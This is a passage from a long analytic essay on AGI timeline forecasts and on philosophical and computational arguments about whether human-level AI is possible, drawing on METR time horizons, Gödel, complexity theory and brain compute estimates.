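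On the forecasting website Metaculus, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" instead moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, when it stood at August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including a particular kind of Turing test and an old Atari game, so the date can slip because nobody has run the tests, even while AI improves.

Some forecasters don't define what they are predicting. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich predicts simply "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report*. Unusually, Benaich grades his own predictions every year. Of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Nobody will be able to grade the AGI prediction unless he says what would count as AGI.

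The boldest recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It has a clearer target, a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it entirely for research than have the best human researchers and no AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. In August, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

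Most of that change came from one investigation. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and estimated how quickly its models were improving on a combined index of many tests. From October 2025 the index rose by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. In what it called a guess, METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed to AI itself. If so, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR removed from the public version the evidence that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change.

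The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He says Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, and complains that forecasters should have reacted months earlier to what the companies were already saying. A new report can be a good reason to change a forecast, but a forecast that moves three years because of one report might move as far after the next, possibly in the other direction.

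| Forecaster | What has to exist | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines that outperform people at every task | About 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| Expert panel | AI better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | – | 2050, if before 2100 (May 2026) |
| Metaculus | One system that passes a list of tests | Before August 2028 (August 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
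| Demis Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | 2030–2035 (December 2025) | 2028–2029 (October 2026) |
| Eli Lifland | A superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 (November 2026) |

These dates are for different kinds of machine, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company could replace its AI researchers with AI in 2027 and still wait decades for a system that does every office job better than the best professionals. None of the definitions requires a machine to think as people do. Hassabis comes closest with his Einstein Test. A system trained only on what people knew by 1911 would have to work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Passing would require a new explanation, although the examiner would still have chosen the problem.

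### Extending the time horizon

Many of the shorter forecasts rely on METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. In spring 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a model with a one-year horizon would need

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7 doublings.

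In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In June Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) lowered their estimates from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The starting point also depends on how reliable the model has to be. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Mythos could complete tasks of only 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate, which leaves more than nine doublings to reach a working year.

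| Doubling time | One working year at 50% success | One working year at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 5.5 months | 3.2 years | 4.3 years |

Counting from spring 2026, these dates run from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2030. The same expert panel that gave 2050 for AGI also expected slow progress on longer tasks, with a median date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks at 80% success. But if task length doubles every four months, Mythos's successors would reach that level in about half a year.

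METR warns that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The calculation starts at 16 hours, so METR can't yet check the trend over any of the seven doublings. The fusion researchers' measure rose just as convincingly until the mid-1990s.

Forecasters must also decide how long a horizon is enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They admit that nobody knows which horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement from three years to one because a new model impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about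 six months.

Some evidence also suggests that test results exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the tasks AI could handle at these companies were much shorter, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He suggests that test designers favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark the answers. His data cover only a few months and don't include Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up.

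Even a reliable one-year horizon might not tell us much about understanding. Copying out a telephone directory by hand would take weeks, and nobody needs to understand it to do so. Suppose that a model has the same small chance of ruining its work in every hour. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then

2^(−*t*/*H*),

where *H* is its 50% horizon. If developers halve the rate of ruinous mistakes, the horizon doubles. In this model a horizon could go from a day to a year through increasing reliability, without the system grasping anything it didn't grasp before.

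Real models don't follow this formula closely. With *H* at 16 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of about five hours, but METR measured three. People also make mistakes during a year-long project and still finish it, because they notice that something has gone wrong and work out why. That is hard to do on an unfamiliar project without understanding it. A one-year horizon would therefore be some evidence of understanding if the tasks were varied and new to the model, and if its successes depended on diagnosing its own errors. METR's horizons come from software tasks, so they are much weaker evidence about other kinds of work. They also don't measure whether a model can decide, as people do during a working year, that a project isn't worth finishing.

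### Whether a new idea is needed

All these extrapolations assume that more of what developers already do will be enough. Armstrong and Sotala call this "grind", as opposed to "insight". People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, usually come out reasonably close to the promised date. But Armstrong and Sotala point out that forecasters need to show that AI requires no insight before they treat it as grind, and many of the predictions they collected lack this step.

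Many researchers doubt that current approaches are enough to produce AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a similar question that the news site Cybernews put to 103 researchers in October 2026. About 52% said a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, 19% said current methods were enough, and 26% said they might be.

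We can't tell from these two surveys whether researchers have become less doubtful, because the questions and samples differed. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. Training models to reason at length before answering became common only in late 2024, and respondents might disagree about whether it is a new approach.

LeCun and Chollet are among the best-known doubters. LeCun rules out LLMs but thinks some other form of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, may produce human-level intelligence. Chollet said in 2024 that the industry's focus on LLMs had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Results on his own test, ARC-AGI-3, have since provided some of the best evidence for LLM-based systems, though they don't prove him wrong about how fast other research might have gone. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind takes neither side. In an essay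 summarised in *Что будет после AGI* (2026), he lists continual learning, world models and the creation of new concepts among the remaining weaknesses, and says researchers haven't agreed whether existing designs can overcome them.

The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* grants the doubters their premise and asks how long a new idea would take. Its author uses "Lindy's Law", a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that we will still be waiting after another *s* years is

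*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

The transformer, the design behind LLMs, appeared in 2017, nine years before the post. If nothing as important has appeared since, the chance of waiting more than nine further years is 9/18, or 50%, and the chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, or 75%. The next such advance therefore has a 25% chance of coming within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives an advance as big as that a 25% chance of coming within a little over five years. He argues that even someone who thinks AGI needs a revolution of this size should give it about a 25% chance of arriving in three to five years.

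A harder test of the rule is the gap in his list between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and the next landmark in 2010. Someone using the rule in 1976 would have given the next landmark a 50% chance of arriving by 1985, 25 years before it did. But the rule would also have given about a 21% chance that the wait would last until 2010 or later, so this one case doesn't refute it.

The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that the next major advance will be the one AGI needs. Lindy's Law, if it works here, estimates when researchers will next produce something as important as the transformer. That advance might make models much cheaper to train without providing what they lack for human-level AI. AGI might also require two new ideas, and Hassabis has allowed for "one or two". The 25% is therefore better read as the chance of some major advance, and the chance that this advance leads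 to AGI must be lower.

The author has two further reasons for expecting little delay. More people work on AI than ever, and the computers are already in place, so a company could scale up a new idea faster than it scaled up the transformer. He also thinks that companies have little reason to look for new ideas while scaling works, and that if scaling stopped working, they would try the proposals they "already have lying around". This assumes that the missing idea is among those proposals. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten cited Steven Byrnes's argument that nobody can turn a system trained to imitate into one that keeps learning, so a system that keeps learning would need a different design from the start. Another reader replied that developers now train LLMs by rewarding right answers as well as by imitation. If Byrnes is correct, much of the existing investment in LLMs might be of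 little help.

### A five-year calculation

An invented example shows how much turns on this dispute. Let *p* be the probability that existing methods are enough for human-level AI. If they are, suppose that developers have an 80% chance of succeeding within five years. If they aren't, suppose that the missing idea has a 3% chance of turning up each year and works as soon as someone has it. Then

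chance within five years = 0.8*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − 0.97⁵).

The last bracket comes to about 0.14. Someone who is fairly confident in existing methods and sets *p* at 0.8 gets 0.64 + 0.03, or 67%, while someone who doubts them and sets *p* at 0.2 gets 0.16 + 0.11, or 27%. Their forecasts would differ by 40 percentage points even if they agreed about every measured trend and benchmark score.

The 3% is also a guess, and it matters much more to the doubter.

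| Chance of the missing idea each year | Total if *p* = 0.8 | Total if *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 20% |
| 3% | 67% | 27% |
| 10% | 72% | 49% |

Claim B hardly matters to the confident forecaster, who thinks the date depends mostly on work that people already know how to do. The doubter's total more than doubles between the first row and the last, and if claim B is right, he has no reliable way to choose a row. He can still say that the total is at least 16%. It would be 16% even if he thought there was no chance of a new idea in the next five years, because he isn't certain that one is needed.

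The example is too simple in at least two ways. A new idea usually needs years of engineering before it works, which lowers the totals. The yearly chance may also change if AI systems do more of the research themselves. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already speeds up measurable progress, but they don't show whether it also helps people find ideas sooner when nobody was looking for them.

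### From "unpredictable" to "not near"

People who accept claim B and think human-level AI needs a new idea often conclude that it must be a long way off, because we have no good reason to expect it soon. This argument fails. If we know nothing about the date, we also have no good reason to expect a long wait, and by the same reasoning we could conclude that the wait will be short.

If the chance of finding the idea is a constant *h* each year, the probability that it first arrives in year *n* is *h*(1 − *h*)^(*n*−1), which gets smaller as *n* grows. The most likely single year is therefore always the next one, because the idea can first arrive in a later year only if nobody finds it before then. At 3% a year, the average wait is 33 years, but there is a 26% chance that the idea will arrive within ten.

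Brooks (2017), the roboticist who told the story about Maes, thought that AGI was possible in principle, but that we had "no real idea yet how to build one" and that it was much further off than many people claimed. As evidence, he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Less than ten years later, AI companies were discussing whether they still needed human programmers. That doesn't refute his view of AGI, but it shows that not knowing how to build something is a poor guide to how long it will take.

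A more careful sceptic would argue from a base rate rather than from ignorance. He could say that most of the ideas people have hoped for took decades or never came, so the chance in any given decade is low. This argument is reasonable and may well be right, but it is a forecast based on past cases that he takes to be similar. Someone who uses it has given up the strict form of claim B that Deutsch defends, under which there is no *h* to estimate.

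Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. They thought the conjecture's age suggested that a proof was probably not imminent. On 20 November 2026, according to Inc. Russia, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof that he had prepared with Claude. It was originally more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since cut it to 76,000. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent technical checks a week after publication, and the main ones succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, has not yet recognised it.

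If the proof stands, it came 14 years after Armstrong and Sotala wrote. By Lindy's Law, a problem open for 153 years has about an 8% chance of being solved within the next 14.

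## Whether anything makes it impossible in principle

Claim C is that no known theory rules out human-level AI. Some critics disagree, because they think physics, mathematics or logic makes it impossible. That would make it different from a problem that is only unsolved, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which has resisted mathematicians for more than 160 years although nobody has shown that a proof is impossible. Nobody can check every theory for a hidden prohibition, but defenders of claim C can give positive reasons to think that a very intelligent machine is possible and examine the barriers that critics have proposed.

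### The argument from universal computation

Deutsch's reasoning leads to an argument with three premises:

1. Physical processes in the brain produce human thought.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical process as accurately as one likes.
3. A good enough simulation of thinking thinks, or at least performs as well as the original.
4. So a computer could think, or at least perform as well as someone who thinks.

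Premise 2 is a version of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a definition of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules, and Turing described a single machine that could do all such calculations, given the right program. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, extended this idea from mathematics to physics by proposing that a single machine could simulate any physical object on which people can experiment.

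He defined simulation by inputs and outputs. A computer simulates an object if, when you prepare the two in corresponding ways and make corresponding measurements, you get each result with the same probability, so that nobody could tell them apart without looking inside.

An ordinary computer can't meet this standard exactly. In classical physics positions and speeds vary continuously, and no digital input can specify a position to infinitely many decimal places. Deutsch therefore described a quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists know, it could simulate every real finite system. It can perform some tasks faster than Turing's machine, but it can compute only the same functions of whole numbers.

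Premise 2 isn't a theorem. Deutsch compares the principle with the conservation of energy. No single observation can refute that law, but physicists would give it up if a well-tested theory contradicted it. A physical device that computes something no Turing machine can is logically possible, and if the brain were such a device, premise 2 might be false. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey of objections to conscious machines, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) cite a proof by Pour-El and Richards that no digital computer can calculate the exact solutions of certain differential equations. They add that nobody knows yet whether brains compute anything of this kind.

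Thinking probably doesn't require exact solutions, because random molecular movements constantly disturb the brain's cells, and thoughts that depended on extreme precision would be disrupted whenever the room got warmer. Small errors in a simulated brain might still grow until the simulated person said something different from the real one. But to think as well as the person, the simulation only has to produce things the person might well have said. Similarly, a month-long weather simulation gets the particular days wrong but still produces realistic weather.

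Searle rejected the stronger version of premise 3, pointing out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But a simulated calculator really does add, and people disagree about whether thinking is more like rain or addition. The weaker version doesn't depend on the answer. By Deutsch's definition, a perfect simulation of a mathematician who communicates only by keyboard would send back proofs as good as hers, as often as she does. That is enough for claim C, provided "very intelligent" describes what a machine can do.

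### Brains as an existence proof

Premise 1 also supports a shorter argument that doesn't mention computers:

1. Physical processes in the brain produce human thought.
2. So the laws of physics permit an object that thinks.
3. Those laws don't distinguish between objects that grow and objects that people make.
4. So they permit an artificial object that thinks.

This argument still works if Deutsch is wrong about universal computers, but its conclusion is weaker because the artificial object might have to be a tank of living neurons, which many people wouldn't call AI. Showing that a program could have human-like intelligence requires premise 2 of the longer argument or something similar.

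Dualists reject premise 1 in both arguments because they believe that the mind is more than the physical brain. Against this, physical changes to the brain affect thinking in great detail. An anaesthetic stops it, and a stroke can take away someone's ability to recognise faces but leave their speech intact. A dualist can reply that damaging a radio also disrupts the play it is broadcasting, even though the play comes from a studio. But the damage distorts the sound of the whole play rather than making one character unable to recognise the others. A dualist could still suppose that the mind uses each part of the brain for a different job, so the evidence makes premise 1 very plausible but doesn't prove it.

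A person can accept premise 1 and still think AGI is impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call their position a form of strict materialism, but they argue that people can never obtain the mathematical models AGI would require.

### From human-level to greater intelligence

Human brains prove only that human intelligence is possible, while claim C is about very intelligent AI. The easiest way to get from one to the other is to imagine improving a human-level machine in ways that need no new principle, such as speeding it up and copying it. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas transistors in a computer chip switch billions of times a second. If a machine could think like a good physicist but 50 times as fast, it would do about a year's thinking every week. A thousand copies that shared their notes would do 50,000 years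 of a physicist's thinking every year.

An obvious objection is that thinking faster doesn't make thought deeper. A dog that thought a thousand times faster still wouldn't learn algebra. Deutsch replies that people, unlike dogs, can understand anything that anyone can explain, given enough time and memory. In his view, a machine could think faster and remember more than people, but it could never have an idea that people couldn't grasp. Others expect that a better design would allow new kinds of thought, just as the human brain, which is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, makes possible thoughts that chimpanzees can't have.

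Claim C doesn't depend on who is right. A thousand tireless physicists working at 50 times human speed would be very intelligent by any ordinary standard, even if we could follow everything they did. They would often have to wait for experiments, so they wouldn't make discoveries 50,000 times as fast as one person. But the waiting would limit their results more than their intelligence.

There is also no reason to think that the cleverest people are at a physical limit. Human brains had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food people could find, and a machine has neither constraint. Chess programs have been better than every human for decades, though this shows only that the human level isn't a ceiling for chess. Nobody has proposed a law of nature that stops general intelligence at exactly Einstein's level, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if there were one.

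### Gödel's theorem

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty results that limit what AI can do or what people can know about it. One limits how far people could contain a superintelligent system. None of them rules out human-level AI, but this only weakly supports claim C, because the survey assumes that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour that achieves its goals.

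In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts the arguments of people who claim to have found a barrier. Some think no computer could carry out the necessary computation. Others think it would take impossibly long, or that no machine could learn it from a realistic amount of data.

The best-known argument that no computer could have human-like intelligence comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply. Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system F (one that never proves both a statement and its negation) that includes basic arithmetic, and construct a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F proved G, G would be false. So if F proves only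 truths, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true. Gödel also showed that F can't prove its own consistency.

Lucas and Penrose apply this to people roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F can prove exactly what a human mathematician can establish.
2. F cannot prove G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So F does not match the mathematician after all, and neither does any other formal system or computer program.

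Premise 3 is the weak point. To see that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. Otherwise, she has established only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. F is supposed to match all her mathematical reasoning, so she would have to know that her reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) note in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that a core objection to Lucas and Penrose is that people can't be certain of this. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that seemed sound to him, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction.

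Panigrahy and Sharan reproduce the argument as a short computer program. It involves a hypothetical AI system, A, that examines other programs and reports whether they will eventually stop, or answers "don't know". The short program runs A on its own code. If A answers that the program will stop, the program loops forever. If A gives any other answer, the program stops. If A never makes a false claim, it can't answer that the program will stop, so the program does stop. Anyone who assumes that A never makes a false claim can prove this in a few lines, but A can't report it.

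Panigrahy and Sharan call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. They count it as human-level only if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they don't claim that people can do something no AI can. A machine that occasionally made mistakes, as all mathematicians do, could still be human-level by their definition.

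People face the same kind of puzzle. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers, and A's trouble with the program is no better evidence that A is less intelligent than its users.

Penrose concludes that the brain must use physical processes that no Turing machine can reproduce. If he is right, premise 2 of the argument from universal computation is false, and a quantum computer of the kind Deutsch described wouldn't help, because it computes the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. But engineers who understood these processes might be able to build a machine that used them, so Penrose's view would rule out thinking computers but not every kind of thinking machine.

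### Learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought may be a form of computation. They claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create a human-like system by machine learning. Their argument is therefore mainly about feasibility. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

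They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave. Each item consists of a situation *s*, which takes up to *n* bits to describe, and something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, whose behaviour is suitable for a human slightly more often than chance:

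P(the program's behaviour suits *s*) ≥ (number of suitable behaviours ÷ number of possible behaviours) + *ε*

If people could do any of ten things in each situation and two of them were suitable, her program would only have to choose a suitable one slightly more than 20% of the time. She doesn't have to produce such a program at every attempt, as long as her chance of doing so isn't negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

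They prove that it is intractable, which means roughly that the work needed grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. If each extra bit doubled the work, for example, a situation of 50 bits would require about 10¹⁵ steps, and one of 300 bits about 10⁹⁰. Three hundred bits is less than forty letters of ordinary computer text. Their "Ingenia theorem" relies on an earlier result about a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone gives you examples of inputs with the answer 0 or 1, and guarantees that one of two things is true:

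- Some short, fast program gets every answer right.
- No short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

You have to find out which is true. This sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science. The proof of the Ingenia theorem then goes like this:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if the inputs were situations and the answers were human behaviour.
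3. Test the program it produces on new examples, and repeat the whole process several times.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, it almost certainly doesn't exist.
5. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the mistake in step 2. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns that would not occur in human behaviour. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on these. The proof requires Dr Ingenia's method to learn every pattern that a computer can generate quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues have shown only that no fast method can learn them all, which computer scientists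 have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then imply that no machine could feasibly learn to classify the photographs, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. But neural networks learned to classify the photographs well in 2012.

The networks succeeded on ImageNet partly because their design gave them an inductive bias that suited photographs. A method that favoured no pattern over any other would have had little chance. Human behaviour has a lot of structure too. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know which inductive bias would be right for AGI, and he says nobody has proved the problem tractable either.

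Someone could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption. Human behaviour would then include patterns that no machine could learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that if the encryption key is missing from the data, nobody should expect a machine to predict the message. Another person couldn't predict it either, so this failure wouldn't make the machine less capable than a human.

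Current systems also fit badly with the theorem. LLMs predict the next word in human-written text far more often than chance, and choosing words is human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even Dr Ingenia's low standard, and that careful tests will always reveal this. If they replied that text is only a small part of what people do, they would need to show that the rest is unlearnable, which their proof doesn't do.

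Guerzhoy later added an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced people. If no physical process could feasibly produce human-level organisms, then either a basic assumption of computer science is wrong or the Earth was almost unimaginably lucky. This doesn't refute the theorem about AI-by-Learning, because evolution didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour. But it is a good reply to the broader claim in the paper's abstract that creating human-like systems is intractable in itself. The argument doesn't show that engineers can create such systems in a reasonable time, since evolution had billions of years and a whole planet.

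### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith don't need a theorem about learning every pattern. They call AGI "mathematically impossible" because of the kind of system a person is:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if it runs an adequate mathematical model of that system.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, made up of a person and his or her surroundings.
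3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system.
4. So no computer will reproduce human intelligence.

For premise 3 they rely on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one case is the same as the average over many cases at one moment. Their example of a process that isn't ergodic is a game from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a coin toss each round decides whether your money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average over many players rises by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a typical player has about as many good rounds as bad ones, so her money changes by a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, because a few players win enormous amounts, while the typical player has about 50p. The average over all the players is therefore a very misleading guide to what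 will happen to a typical one.

Landgrebe and Smith think human life is like this, but without the simple rules. Machine learning works reliably only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. People and their surroundings keep changing, so excellent results in training don't guarantee good results later.

They also reply to the argument from universal computation:

- The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is a conjecture, and in their view modern physics doesn't support it.
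- To simulate a brain, someone would need equations for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their starting state, as well as information about everything around them. Nobody could measure all this.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events, and wouldn't be able to predict an open environment.

The second reply is a strong objection to building AI by copying a brain particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that a simulation could be possible in principle even if nobody can obtain the model, and they say they don't consider such systems uncomputable once someone knows their dynamics. Their thesis is therefore compatible with claim C in this debate's usual sense of "in principle", although they are confident that nobody will ever obtain the model.

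The third reply sets the wrong standard, because a person doesn't need to predict an open environment to be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. So a physical system can cope with a changing world without an adequate model of it. An exact simulation of a brain, connected to the same world, would cope equally well.

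Premise 1 is also doubtful. Engineers built aeroplanes without an adequate model of a bird, and evolution produced brains without any model. A machine could likewise become intelligent without reproducing any particular person. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a computer can run only mathematical models, and that these will fail whenever the world changes in ways their training didn't cover. But the lack of a guarantee that a model will succeed doesn't make its failure certain. People also learn from a limited past, with no guarantee that it will prepare them for the future.

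Landgrebe and Smith's argument may also prove too much. They write that complex systems include all organisms and all of inanimate nature, and that mathematical models can't capture how such systems behave. Yet astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. Landgrebe and Smith allow that partial models can work for limited purposes, so they need to explain why intelligence requires more than a very good partial model.

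Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests whose material is absent from their training data. They support this with OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and evidence that some models had seen the solutions. When a harder test with unpublished code first appeared, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that faulty tests don't show that AGI is impossible. GPT-6 Astra's results on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 count against their prediction, since no training text contained those games. They could fairly answer that a small game with fixed rules is nothing like an open environment.

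### Performance and understanding

Searle's Chinese room argument is a different kind of objection, because he grants that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Even if he is right that running a program isn't enough for understanding, a program could match or exceed people at every task that consists of giving good answers. His argument therefore counts against claim C only if "intelligent" implies understanding.

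Some theories of consciousness imply that a machine could behave just like a person without being conscious. According to integrated information theory, for example, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. The theory measures this by a number called Φ (phi), and a system whose Φ is zero is not conscious. Campero and colleagues explain that Φ is zero for any system in which signals travel in only one direction, and that such a system can implement any input–output function.

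Campero and colleagues classify fourteen objections to conscious digital machines by whether they concern a machine's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical construction. Only three concern inputs and outputs: the argument from Gödel's theorem, Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems, and the objection that the necessary computation would take too long. The other eleven concern how a machine produces its behaviour or what it is made of. An engineer who cares only about performance could ignore most of these eleven, but they matter to someone who wants a machine that thinks as people do.

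### How much computing a brain does

A thinking machine could still be infeasible if it needed too much computing power. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the requirement in several ways. One method starts with the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. There are about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to imitate the effect of each signal, the total is

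10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ simple operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. A single chip of the kind OpenAI used to train Astra can perform more than that.

We can also compare a person's upbringing with a model's training. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ by the age of thirty. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

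| Assumed rate of the brain (operations a second) | Total over 30 years | GPT-4's training as a multiple of that total |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 |

By the estimates in the first two rows, developers had already used more computation on GPT-4 than a brain uses in thirty years. If those estimates are right, current models don't differ from people because they lack computing power. But GPT-4 wasn't as capable as a thirty-year-old in every respect, so the total number of operations is a poor guide to ability.

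Carlsmith's calculation assumes that signals between neurons carry out most of the brain's processing. If chemical processes inside the cells matter more, the brain's true rate could be much higher. The calculation also ignores memory and the time a computer spends moving data, which often limits real machines more than arithmetic does. A baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and nobody knows how many operations to count for that. Most importantly, the estimate assumes the right software, which nobody knows how to write.

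The estimate is also for matching what a brain does, not for the detailed simulation described in premise 2. An ordinary computer needs about 2ⁿ numbers to store the full quantum state of *n* particles, even if each particle has only two possible states. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and Landgrebe and Smith count 10²⁶ particles in a brain. A quantum computer would avoid this exponential growth, but it would need at least as many parts as the brain has particles. Anyone building a thinking machine will therefore have to leave out most of the physical detail and keep only what matters for thinking.

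Energy doesn't seem to impose a limit near the human level either. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A machine using twenty watts, as the brain does, could therefore erase up to about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Even if every arithmetic operation erased a thousand bits, the machine could perform 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 7,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Today's chips are far less efficient than that, but a data centre can use far more than twenty watts.
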